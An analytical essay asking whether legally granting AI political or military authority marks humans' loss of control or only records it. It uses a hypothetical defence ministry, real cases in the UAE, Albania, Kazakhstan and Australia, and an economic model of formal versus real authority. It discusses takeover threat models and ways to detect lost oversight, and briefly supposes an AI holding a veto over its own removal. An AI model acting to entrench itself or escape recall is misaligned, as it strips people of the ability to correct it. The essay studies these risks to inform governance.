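# Is formal political authority for AI the decisive threshold or a lagging indicator?

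## What the dispute is about

Formal authority is the recognised legal right to make binding decisions or give binding orders. Ministers, generals and judges have it. Effective control is the ability to set aims and reliably achieve them, with or without that right. In a working state the same people usually have both, but a regent may govern while a child king holds the title. Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for analysis, drafting and planning, and this raises the question of which kind of power to watch. Suppose a state passes an open legal act that gives an AI system command of a government or military function (a formal handover). The dispute is about whether people would lose control at that moment, or whether the act would only record a loss that had happened years before.

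The threshold view holds that the handover of formal authority to an AI is the decisive event, because state institutions act on legal titles. Soldiers obey the person the law names as commander, treasuries pay on the authorised official's signature, and courts enforce decisions that come from the right office. As long as a person holds the title, they can legally refuse an AI's advice, however habitual following it has become. After a handover, the AI's orders are binding, and anyone who resists them breaks the law. If this view is right, a state that never grants an AI formal authority will not lose control to it.

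The lagging-indicator view holds that AI receives formal authority only after it already does the work of governing. People who depend on AI to learn what is happening, identify their options, write their orders and move their supplies still have the right to refuse what it provides, but they can no longer use that right because they have no replacement. Institutions are also unlikely to give command to a system they do not already depend on. On this view, a legislature that votes to grant AI authority is ratifying an existing arrangement, and banning such a vote would do little more than withhold the formal title.

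Most of the writing treats formal authority as a lagging indicator, and it is recent. AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described leaders who keep "nominal authority" over automated institutions and one day find that they do not control them. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) argued that the date that matters is when nobody can change course any longer, which may fall years before any AI rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, named the loss of human influence through many small replacements of human work and judgment, with no seizure of power. Niu's *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) drew on a pattern from imperial China, in which the emperor keeps the final say while the people who sort and draft his papers govern. Two publications from RAND, an American research institute, followed within months. Moon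 and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026) modeled mathematically how human deciders lose their say, and Boudreaux's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) warned that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" of loss.

The threshold view has no comparable literature. The closest view is a popular picture of AI takeover in which AIs would be "firmly in political control of the world". Kokotajlo calls this the obvious interpretation, and he wrote his essay to correct it. It still differs from the threshold view, since an AI that monopolised violence could rule without holding any office. The thin literature is a poor reason to dismiss the threshold view, because people seldom write papers defending what they take for granted, and lawyers and soldiers tend to take it for granted that command is a matter of law.

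### A defence ministry, in four stages

A hypothetical defence ministry in a democracy first buys an AI system that summarises field and intelligence reports, so the minister reads two pages each morning instead of two hundred. Her staff still write every order. In the second stage, the system drafts the orders too. Officers edit the drafts heavily at first and then lightly, and the minister signs them. In the third stage, the system runs supply, deciding which depots to fill, which units get fuel and spare parts, and when. The quartermasters retire and the ministry does not replace them. Finally, parliament passes an act that makes the system commander of the armed forces.

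People could disagree about when control was lost. One answer is the date of Parliament's act, which anybody can look up. A colonel who tried to write an order without the system during the second stage would give an earlier date, because she found that nobody on her staff remembered how. A logistics officer might name the week the last quartermaster left. Someone could even argue for the first stage, because a minister who reads only summaries cannot know what they omit.

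The dispute is partly about what "control" means. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control don't first define it. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control comes in degrees and always depends on at least who has it and at what level. In the ministry, the officers who used to allocate fuel lose control of it in the third stage. But the minister keeps control at her level if she can still decide that the country will defend an ally and make that happen. She may even have gained some control if the trucks now arrive on time.

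Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. People tend to overlook this possibility when they argue about handing command to an AI. If the supply system breaks down and nobody can repair it, the minister loses control of her army and no one else gains it.

To be answerable, the question must therefore specify who has control and over what. In this dispute, the relevant question is whether the elected government, acting through its minister, can still set the aims of the armed forces and reliably achieve them.

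### Cause, timing and policy

Even with that settled, two people can argue past each other about the ministry, because the dispute runs together three questions:

- **Cause:** does the formal handover itself move control?
- **Timing:** does the handover come before or after the loss?
- **Policy:** is the handover the best place for a prohibition?

Even if the handover of formal political authority to AI comes late, it could still change something, and a ban on it could still be worth the effort. People who think the handover comes late usually reject both possibilities.

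The first question is whether a formal handover causes control to move, and the answer depends on how much control the ministry still has when the handover happens. In one version of the ministry, the staff write a rival draft every week and run the depots by hand for a month each year. The minister sometimes rejects the system's plan, and the army moves as she directs. An act that made the system commander would take real power from her on the day it came into force. In another version, nobody has written an order unaided for six years, and the same act would change little except who formally holds command. Each view is essentially a forecast about which of these ministries a state is likely to have by the time its parliament votes.

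The timing of a formal handover of authority does not show whether it causes a loss of human control. A handover can do further harm even after most control is gone. Suppose a minister signs whatever an AI system drafts but can still decline to start a war, which requires no staff work. A law transferring her authority to the system would remove that power too. An early handover canũ have no effect, since a government seeking publicity might name an AI commander by statute while its generals go on deciding everything.

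The policy question depends instead on whether outsiders could detect a breach, whether governments would agree to the rule, and how they would try to get round it. An act that moves a great deal of control could still be a bad target for a ban if states can easily evade it. The ministry could obey a law against AI commanders indefinitely by employing a general who signs every draft. An example from economics shows why an act that moves little control might still be a good target.

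### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort statistics by when they change direction relative to the economy as a whole. A leading indicator turns first. New claims for unemployment insurance, for example, are one of the ten components of the leading index published by the Conference Board, a business research group. The index turns around seven months ahead of the business cycle, according to the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*. A coincident indicator turns at about the same time as the economy. A lagging indicator turns only after the change it indicates has happened.

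The unemployment rate at the end of a recession is the standard example of a lagging indicator. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), whose committee dates American recessions, reports in its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* that economic activity reached its low point in June 2009, but unemployment kept rising for another four months. After the low point of March 1991, it rose for fifteen months. Anyone relying on the unemployment rate alone would have thought the recession was still under way well into the recovery.

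Unemployment behaves differently at the start of a recession. It rose from 4.4 per cent in May 2007 to 5.0 per cent in December 2007, when economic activity peaked, so it moved before that downturn. Hornstein (2023), in *Unemployment Changes as Recession Indicators*, treats changes in unemployment as a coincident indicator for the start of recessions. A statistic can therefore lag at one turning point and not at another. Formal authority may likewise come late in one ministry and early in another. Calling it a lagging indicator is a claim about how states will probably adopt AI.

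The NBER committee's announcements are closer to how the lagging-indicator view sees a handover. The committee waits until it has no doubt about a turning point before announcing it. It announced the peak of December 2007 on 1 December 2008, and for the twelve turning points since 1980 the delay has ranged from four to twenty-one months. The announcement only records a turn that has already happened. A rise in unemployment also comes late, but it deepens the slump because people who lose their jobs spend less. A legal grant of command might only record a transfer of control, or it might also carry the transfer further.

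Late signs can also make good triggers. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the American government automatically send money to individuals once the unemployment rate has risen by at least 0.50 percentage points. Brookings' *How will we know when a recession is coming* explains that this rise is measured by comparing the rate's three-month average with its minimum over the previous twelve months. By the time the gap reaches half a point, the economy is already in recession, but the trigger is still useful because anybody can check the number, officials have little room to argue about it, and money can still reduce the damage to come. The government also doesn't have to wait for the committee's verdict.

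The usefulness of a late threshold depends on what people can still save when they reach it, and in this respect AI differs from recessions. Recessions end, and a government that acts a few months into one can still soften it. But a government that first notices its loss of control on the day it formally hands authority to AI may have no means left to respond.

### Thresholds, red lines and the point of no return

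A threshold is a level or event at which something changes, though the change need not be sudden. Moon and Boudreaux report several theories in which human decision-making erodes gradually until, past a certain level, the skills, institutions and political standing needed to reclaim it may no longer exist. This dispute uses "decisive threshold" more narrowly, to mean an event that itself shifts control, so that preventing the event prevents the loss of control.

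A red line is an agreed prohibition on a specific act, with a response expected if anyone crosses it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, describes red lines as specific, non-negotiable prohibitions and divides them into two kinds. Some forbid people to use AI in certain ways, such as for mass surveillance. Others forbid certain behaviours by the AI system itself, and developers must design the system so that it cannot behave in those ways. A ban on formally handing political authority to AI would be of the first kind, since it would bind the governments that might hand it over.

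Writers often combine the question of where a rule should draw the line with the question of where the danger begins. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), for example, red lines define the thresholds of unacceptable risk. Separating the two questions helps here because a rule can apply well before the danger it guards against. A state that thought the dangerous change occurred in the third stage of the ministry's story might sensibly draw its line in the second.

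The need for precision, however, favors formal authority as the threshold. According to the OECD essay, it is hard to say exactly when an AI system is "power-seeking", and easier to define a ban on self-replication, which involves identifiable actions and outcomes. A formal handover meets this standard well because it has a text, a vote and a date. "Too much reliance on AI drafts" has no such markers, so a ministry accused of it could dispute the charge for years.

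A ban also differs from Sahm's trigger because people know about it in advance and can adjust to it, whereas the trigger takes effect after the event. Even in the second stage, a ministry that must always supply a human commander has some reason to keep officers who are able to command. It is unclear how strong that reason is, because the law could not easily require the commander to be competent.

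The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer significantly change the outcome, even if the outcome arrives later. Kokotajlo, who made the term central to this debate, allows that people might lose influence gradually over several years and that no single day need mark the change. The point of no return can also fall on a different date from the loss of effective control. If the ministry loses control of its supplies for a month and wins it back, it has not passed the point of no return. The point of no return comes first if the minister still gets her way today but the last people who could run the army without the system have gone and no one is left to train others.

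The value of banning the final act depends a good deal on how long the ministry would need to train new quartermasters. If it could train them within a year, the losses of the third stage could be repaired, and because of the ban a minister would still have the legal authority to order the repair. If nobody could train them at all, the ban could help only through what it had led the ministry to do earlier, while the quartermasters were still at work.

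## What it would mean for an AI to hold formal authority

In the last stage of the ministry's story, parliament passes an act making the system commander of the armed forces. The act creates an office that the rest of the state recognises, or delegates the powers of an existing one. It makes the system's orders binding, even those that no human has approved. It also determines who may take the command back, through what it provides or leaves out. These three parts of formal authority don't always occur together. An honorary colonel, for example, has an office but can't order anyone to do anything. A junior official with a little-known title may still bind the treasury every day by approving small grants.

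An AI has some formal authority if the law requires other people to comply with its output without a human first signing or confirming it, even if the AI has no official title. If a human must still sign or confirm, the AI has no formal authority, however closely that human follows its advice.

Recall needs more care than the other two parts. Most officials exercise authority that somebody else has lent them. A minister who lets an official issue licences in her name can end the arrangement when she likes, and usually answers for what the official does in the meantime. A transfer that no human can lawfully undo is much rarer, and an ordinary act of parliament would seldom achieve it. The act could forbid the minister to override the system's orders, but next year's parliament could repeal it. To prevent repeal, the drafters would have to entrench the grant in a constitution or give the system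 a veto over its own removal.

The right to stop an AI's order is separate from the right to end its authority altogether. For visas or public contracts, the right to end its authority is probably enough, since a legislature can cancel the arrangement and compensate the people it harmed. In a war that lasts an afternoon, that right is worth very little, and the right to stop an order is the one that matters.

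Between plain advice and unanswerable command there are several degrees, listed here by how much the law gives the system:

1. a seat as an adviser, without a vote
2. a named office whose legal acts remain a human's
3. a vote in a body that makes binding decisions
4. a power to decide alone, which a human can withdraw
5. command that no human may countermand

### An adviser in the cabinet

The United Arab Emirates has given its National Artificial Intelligence System the lowest of these positions, but on a very wide range of bodies. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that from January 2026 the system would be an "advisory member" of the cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies. It is to analyse these bodies' decisions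 in real time, give technical advice and make their policies more efficient. By July 2026 Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* described the membership in the present tense.

An adviser's recommendations are not binding, so if the system recommends a fuel subsidy and the ministers ignore it, the recommendation has no legal effect. But the system can comment on the same proposal in the agency that wrote it, in the Ministerial Development Council, and in the cabinet. The council, which the government has since renamed, reviews policies and draft laws and makes recommendations to the cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council*. How much influence this gives the system depends on how often ministers depart from its advice, which its job description doesn't show.

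The AI adviser's cabinet seat may be the less important part of the Emirati programme. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the government also aims to use agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, across half of its sectors and operations within two years. If some of those agents issue permits or fines without a human's approval, they will have more formal authority than the cabinet adviser, though they will probably get much less publicity.

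### Albania's "minister"

Diella began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would fight corruption in public contracts, and AP (2025) reported that it would be a member of the cabinet. The post carried almost no legal power, although no other government has given an AI system a grander title.

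The two presidential decrees behind the appointment made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that when Diella first addressed parliament, Rama gave the avatar the floor in his own speaking time, on the ground that the decree made it part of his responsibilities.

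Thirty-nine opposition deputies asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that concerned Diella. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet or an official of any constitutional body. It described Diella as a platform that helps officials process data on public tenders, has no legal personality and cannot act independently. It added that a technological tool cannot create, enlarge, transfer or replace a power that the constitution and the law give to an official. The official who has the legal power remains responsible for anything done through such a system, as the news site 24-ore reports in *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026).

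The court decided only that it could not review the decrees on the grounds the deputies had raised. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stresses that the court did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The majority held that the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to Diella because Diella is not a person and so could not be a minister. From the opposition's point of view, this reasoning is a little circular.

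Diella has had little practical power either. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that a year after the appointment it had no ministry, staff or budget of its own, and that the head of the public procurement agency said its role in tenders was "still in development", with the technical specifications only just written. Prosecutors were investigating managers of the state agency that built Diella for allegedly rigging tenders, but had no sign that anyone had used the platform to do it. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that in November 2026 Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, for procurement and said anyone with doubts would be able to check the process by hand.

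The court's ruling would not change if the procurement system worked well and officials accepted everything it recommended. The officials would still have legal power and responsibility for each contract. The ruling does not settle who or what chose the winner.

### A vote in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had become a "digital independent member" of its board with voting rights. The fund has $96 billion in assets (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai (2025) in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*.

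A vote is different in kind from advice because it counts toward the board's decision. Samruk-Kazyna's board can set the price of the fund's shares, buy or sell a tenth or more of another company, and take on large debts (Ospanov, 2025, *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*). If the human directors split closely on one of these questions, SKAI's vote could decide it.

SKAI's vote does not appear to have decided anything so far. A director of the fund told reporters that by 6 January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven questions on the agenda, and had voted "for" on practically all of them, as had the other members (BAQ.KZ, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*, 2026). That is 18 to 42 questions in total. The agreement may mean that management settles disputes before they reach the board, as happens in many companies. It may also reflect the material the fund gave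 the system, which includes the board's own decisions since 2008, since a system that draws on seventeen years of approvals could easily produce more of them.

The seat's legal basis is weak. Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to sit on a board. The fund replied to a shareholders' association that a separate law on the fund lets the government, its sole shareholder, elect the board. Ospanov answers that this provision covers who chooses the directors and doesn't change who is eligible. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that in January 2026 the association published a reply from the financial regulator, which took the same view and said Article 54(1) is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it. The regulator added that an independent director must exercise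 professional judgment and bear personal responsibility.

Ospanov observes that people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its part in meetings and, when the board votes by post, sign its ballot. The law forbids directors to delegate their functions, so each of these steps might count as a breach. It is also unclear whose vote it is, because someone who chooses which papers the system receives has a good deal of influence over the result without being a director.

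SKAI kept its seat in spite of the regulator, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still listed it, after seven people, in late August 2026. Kemelova writes that on 1 December President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's "ineffective boards of directors" and gave the government a month to prepare reforms. He appears to have meant the human directors. Still, the government that elected SKAI can remove it, so its vote carries little independence.

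### When a program's decision counts as the minister's

The clearest example of a computer with power to decide is in Australian migration law. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958, which parliament added in 2001, allows the minister to arrange for computer programs, "under the Minister's control", to make decisions and exercise powers under migration law. The minister is then "taken to have" made whatever decision the program made.

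Suppose someone applies for a visa online and a program grants it within a minute, without any official reading the application. The visa is still valid, and an airline or a border officer has to treat it as the minister's decision. By the test of the last legal step, the program made the decision, because no human act comes between its output and the change in the applicant's rights.

An administrative lawyer would say that Australia has kept formal authority with the minister, because section 495A attributes every decision the program makes to her. The program holds no office and cannot appear in court to defend a refusal. If a decision is unlawful, the minister has to answer for it. She can also end the arrangement, and the following section, 495B, lets her replace some of the program's decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant.

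Both descriptions are accurate. The minister holds the office and the responsibility, but a program can make a binding decision without any human judgment in the individual case. That puts section 495A at the fourth degree, a recallable power to decide, though the minister keeps the title. It also shows that a legislature can grant this kind of power without using the words "artificial intelligence" or appointing an AI to an office. The section refers to "computer programs" and doesn't distinguish a short checklist in code from a large model whose reasoning nobody can follow. The phrase "under the Minister's control" might impose a limit. A lawyer could argue that a program nobody in the department could explain or alter doesn't meet that condition, though it isn't obvious how much control a court would require.

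*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, which the Full Court of Australia's Federal Court decided in 2018, shows what happens without such a clause. Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered details into a template for bulk letters, and the resulting letter said Pintarich could settle by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included interest. He borrowed the money and paid. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never agreed to waive the rest of the interest.

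The judges sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion by a mental process and then express it outwardly. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived, so there was no decision. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought that the law's picture of a human who first makes up his mind and then announces the result fitted badly with automated decision-making, and that officials should not be able to so easily disown what their systems send out.

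*Pintarich* concerned a form letter rather than AI, and tax law rather than migration law, but the comparison is still useful. An automated output under section 495A binds the state because parliament has provided that it will, whereas the letter in *Pintarich* bound nobody because no such provision applied and no human had reached a decision. The presence or absence of formal authority had a practical effect, in this case a large bill. This supports one part of the threshold view, that institutions act on legal status. It does not show that control over migration policy moved from Australia's government to a program in 2001, because the minister continued to set the rules that the program applied.

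### Command that no human may countermand

No publicly known case reaches the fifth degree. In all four examples, people can lawfully end the arrangement. The Emirati leadership can withdraw the adviser's seat. Rama is responsible for Diella, and the Kazakh government elects SKAI's board. The Australian minister can stop using the program, or parliament can repeal the section.

Secret military arrangements could be an exception, since a government would have reasons not to announce one. People worry most about nuclear launch, and some nuclear powers have promised that humans will make that decision. But a machine that fires automatically under fixed conditions does not thereby hold legal command, because someone chose the conditions and may still have the right to change them. If there were no time to change them during an attack, humans would lose effective control without any change in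 the law of command.

Nobody can therefore test the strongest form of the threshold view on an existing case. The handovers that have happened are revocable, partial or ceremonial, so they are only weak evidence of what an irrevocable grant of authority would do.

### How firmly the law requires a human

The rules that keep AI systems out of office vary a good deal in strength. The American president, who is commander-in-chief, must be a natural-born citizen at least thirty-five years old, and changing that would normally take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Amending Albania's constitution also requires a two-thirds majority of the Assembly. Britain has no entrenched constitution, so an ordinary act of parliament could in principle put an AI system in charge of the army. International law also contains traces of the assumption that commanders are human.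 Under the Third Geneva Convention, militia members qualify as prisoners of war only if, among other conditions, their commander is "a person responsible for his subordinates".

Kazakhstan's rule on company directors is much weaker because it is an ordinary statute. Parliament could exempt the fund with one sentence, but it hasn't needed to. According to Ospanov, a board's decision can be challenged in court only by a shareholder or by a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision. The fund's sole shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI. Similarly, in Albania, the court held that the deputies were not entitled to bring a dispute about the division of powers. A legal bar on AI office-holders does little if the people who could enforce it are the ones who made the appointment.

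The more serious weakness is that most of these rules restrict who can hold an office but not who or what does its work. A defence act could include a clause modelled on section 495A, under which the minister "is taken to have given" any order an AI system issues. In many countries an ordinary majority could pass it. The minister and the commander-in-chief would still be human, but soldiers would have to obey orders that no person had considered. A law against AI commanders would not prevent this unless it also covered the attribution of orders.

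Courts might object that the legislature had given away too much authority. It is hard to predict whether that objection would succeed because, as Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) note in *The Digital Gorilla*, the rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review all presuppose human decision-makers. They also note that agencies increasingly rely on AI to interpret and carry out policy.

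### Titles without power, and power without titles

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go further and argue that some AI systems are already "de facto centers of power", although the law treats them as tools. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants, approve loans and coordinate logistics with little human involvement. The argument is mainly conceptual, and the examples show influence over outcomes more clearly than control in the sense used here. A bank, for instance, still chooses how much risk to take and can usually replace its loan model. But they are right that looking only for AI systems that hold office would miss all of these.

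Searching by title would also turn up the wrong systems. Diella was called a minister for a year before anyone had finished specifying what it would do in a tender, while Australia's visa programs have had legal effect for years without a name or persona. Diella would come first in a ranking by title, but the visa programs would probably be well ahead if systems were ranked by how many people's legal rights they change without a human looking at the case.

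This also complicates the claim that institutions grant authority only to systems they already depend on. Samruk-Kazyna gave SKAI a vote before it had attended a meeting, apparently in part because being first in the region was good publicity. Such early grants don't refute the lagging-indicator view, because that view is about real command, which nobody gave SKAI or Diella. But they do mean that a formal grant, like a human signature on an order, is poor evidence of who actually has control.

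## How to tell who has effective control

If titles and signatures are poor evidence of who has control, an observer needs a better test. Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, with the further condition that the goal can't be a foregone conclusion. Everyone who wants the sun to rise gets what they want, but nobody controls the sunrise. Similarly, if an army would defend an ally whatever its minister ordered, a minister who wants the ally defended gets the result she wants, but her orders don't produce it.

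### What control requires

Chin and colleagues identify four requirements for control, which they take largely from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves.

The first requirement is the ability to set goals and keep revising them. The defence minister's strategic goal might be to deter an invasion, while filling a particular depot by Friday is an operational goal that serves it. If the depot floods, somebody has to choose another one, and occasionally the strategic goal itself has to change. If the minister could launch a ten-year rearmament programme but couldn't redirect it after an election, she would fail this requirement even if the programme ran perfectly.

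She also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, turns on the heating and then measures the effect. The ministry senses through field reports, decides through the minister and her staff, and acts through orders and trucks. The minister doesn't lose control just because the AI system enters this loop, since she never had to carry out every part of it herself. A delivery company doesn't steer its trucks, but it controls its deliveries if the drivers reliably make them. The loop must still work towards her goals, however. No loop can measure everything, so her goals should also determine what the reports and summaries cover.

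The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues call this requisite variety, after a law that the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby formulated in 1956. A heater that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. They count only what a system will do in operation, not everything it can do. If a ministry employs two hundred officers who know how to write orders but its procedures never let them write any, their skill will be of little use when the drafting system fails.

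Finally, subordinates' goals have to support the superior's goals wherever the two interact. A driver's wish to learn the guitar doesn't matter to the delivery company unless he skips his last three stops to get to a lesson. This requirement conflicts with the need for capacity, because a subordinate with more freedom to respond to surprises usually has more freedom to pursue other goals. If the superior removes that freedom, the subordinate may no longer be able to cope with surprises.

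Chin and colleagues accept that nobody meets all four requirements perfectly, so their list is more useful for finding out what has gone wrong in a ministry than for working out who runs it.

### Changing the aim

A more direct test, which follows from the definition, is whether the outcome would change if the people who are supposed to be in control wanted something else.

Chin and colleagues in effect distinguish between being in control of a particular goal and being in control overall. A minister is in control of a goal if she can reliably achieve it, and she may be in control of one goal but not another. She is in control overall only if she is free to choose among goals. Watching her achieve the same goal for ten years therefore doesn't reveal whether she could have achieved a different one.

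Suppose the system's plans have always kept most of the army on the northern border, and the minister has always agreed. Then she decides to move two brigades to the south coast. If the orders, fuel and trucks follow her decision in about the time such a move usually takes, she has control at this level. But if the draft plans keep coming back with the brigades in the north, shortages always seem to fall on the southern depots, and her staff can't produce a plan of their own, she has been agreeing with the system for years without directing it.

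The new aim has to be attainable. A minister who wants to conquer a larger neighbour with two brigades will fail, and her failure isn't evidence about AI. Generals who preferred the north for their own reasons resisted ministers long before automation, so one should compare what she can change now with what she could have changed before the system arrived. The result also depends on whose aims one varies. If the brigades move when the chief of staff changes his mind but not when the minister does, a human controls the army, but the elected government doesn't.

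This test sometimes happens through an election, when a new government arrives with different aims and anyone can check whether the ministry's plans change. A government can also run the test deliberately, by giving the staff and the system an unfamiliar aim in a planning exercise. But exercises are a little artificial, and most new governments want much the same from their armies as the old ones did, so observers will often have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how much the minister knows and how often she says no.

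### When the subordinate knows more

Economists have a standard model of how a person can keep the right to make a decision while someone else effectively makes it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority from "real authority", their name for effective control over a decision. In the model, a principal, such as a board of directors, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as the company's managers, investigates the options and recommends one. Here the principal is the minister and the agent is the AI system.

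Neither knows at the outset which projects are any good. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent finds out, she accepts his recommendation, because some of the other projects would be disastrous and she can't tell which. If neither finds out, nothing happens. The agent therefore gets his way when he is informed and she isn't:

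agent's real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose that at first the minister and the system each have a 60 per cent chance of understanding a given decision. The system's real authority is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so it decides about a quarter of the time and she decides 60 per cent of the time. Some years later the law is the same, but the system has improved and she reads only its summaries. Her chance of understanding a decision is now 5 per cent and the system's is 95 per cent, so its real authority is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

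This figure gives every decision equal weight. The 5 per cent that the minister still decides might include every decision about war and peace. Aghion and Tirole describe superiors who deliberately build a reputation for intervening only in important matters, and a minister who did this would keep more control than the figure suggests.

Whether she is worse off depends on how far the system's preferences match hers. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence. In the simplest version of the model, congruence is the probability, a, that both prefer the same project. The principal gets a payoff of 1 from her preferred project and 0 from the agent's when it differs. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected payoff is:

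E + (1 − E) × e × a

| | System shares her preference 90% of the time (a = 0.9) | System shares her preference half the time (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive minister (E = 0.6, e = 0.6) | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Reliant minister (E = 0.05, e = 0.95) | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The minister does better by giving up nearly all of the decisions when the system's goals usually match hers. The two arrangements serve her equally well at a congruence of about 0.83. The full model also subtracts the effort she spends becoming informed, and since two hundred pages take longer to read than two, relying on the system can be the better choice even below 0.83. So a minister who delegates heavily isn't necessarily lazy or naive.

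Aghion and Tirole give another reason to delegate. An agent who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. They show that a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded, because a busy boss can't stifle her subordinates' initiative. This argument probably applies poorly to AI, since a system will read the reports whether or not its recommendations are likely to be followed.

The principal's side of the model carries over much better. Her gain from knowing a little more is proportional to 1 − ea, because her own inquiry is wasted whenever the agent would have recommended her favourite project anyway. At a congruence of 0.9, improving the system from e = 0.6 to e = 0.95 cuts this factor from 0.46 to about 0.15, so a sensible minister has much less reason to check a better assistant's work. Deadlines have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole find that the more urgent a decision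 is, the more likely the principal is to approve the proposal with little or no review.

The table can also show what happens when the minister's aims change. Suppose congruence is 0.9 only because she and the system have happened to favour the same plans, and it falls to 0.5 when she changes her mind. The attentive minister's payoff drops from 0.82 to 0.72, while the reliant minister, who had been better off, drops from 0.86 to 0.50. If the system had instead adopted her new aims, congruence would have stayed at 0.9 and neither payoff would have fallen. Congruence is 0.9 in both cases before her aims change, so a good record is weak evidence that a system follows its minister.

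#### What a formal handover would change in the model

We can also use the model to calculate how much the minister would lose if parliament transferred the formal right to decide to the system. When only one of them is informed, that party's choice takes effect whoever has the formal right. The right matters only when both are informed and they disagree, which happens with probability E × e × (1 − a). At a congruence of 0.5, the attentive minister would lose 0.18 from the transfer and the reliant minister about 0.02. The reliant minister's small loss fits the lagging-indicator view, which holds that formal authority changes hands after effective control has already shifted.

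This calculation assumes that both parties' knowledge stays fixed, but Aghion and Tirole show that it wouldn't. A principal who gives up formal authority has less reason to stay informed, because she can no longer act on what she learns against the agent's wishes. The transfer would therefore lower E. This hardly matters for a minister whose E is already down to 0.05, but handing authority to a system that the minister still understood could start the decline.

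They also point out in a footnote that the uninformed principal's helplessness depends on an assumption. In the basic model, any project the agent would recommend is at least as good for her as doing nothing, so she has no reason to refuse. If some of his possible projects would hurt her, and he can prove which ones, she can withhold her approval until he rules them out. A minister who understands nothing about a plan can still make the system justify it, as long as the plan needs her signature. I would not make too much of this for AI, because she has to be able to check the proof, and she couldn't check a four-hundred-page analysis that only another AI system can follow.

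#### Counting refusals

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux likewise proposes tracking how often humans override an AI's recommendations. He also proposes looking at how much time they have to decide and whether the AI handles one task or many.

A low override rate does not by itself show that the minister has effective control. In the model, she rejects a proposal if she is informed and disagrees, so the rate is E × (1 − a). An attentive minister whose system shares her preference 90 per cent of the time rejects 6 per cent of its proposals. A reliant minister whose system shares her preference only half the time rejects 2.5 per cent. Both rates are low, but the attentive minister is in charge and the reliant one mostly isn't. If the rate falls over several years, the system may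 have learned what the minister wants, or she may have stopped reading its proposals.

Aghion and Tirole also warn that a powerful superior may seldom need to overrule anyone, because agents don't propose projects they know will fail. An AI system trained on a minister's past refusals might behave in the same way, so zero overrides could mean that she has complete control or none. One way to tell which would be to slip a few deliberately bad drafts into her papers and count how many she catches. That count would come closer to measuring E than the number of overrides does.

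They also suggest finding out whom people try to influence. Arms manufacturers spend a lot of money to learn who makes the decisions. If they stop taking generals to lunch and start hiring people to influence the documents that the ministry's system reads, they have probably noticed that the system now has more control over decisions than the generals do.

### Counting coalitions

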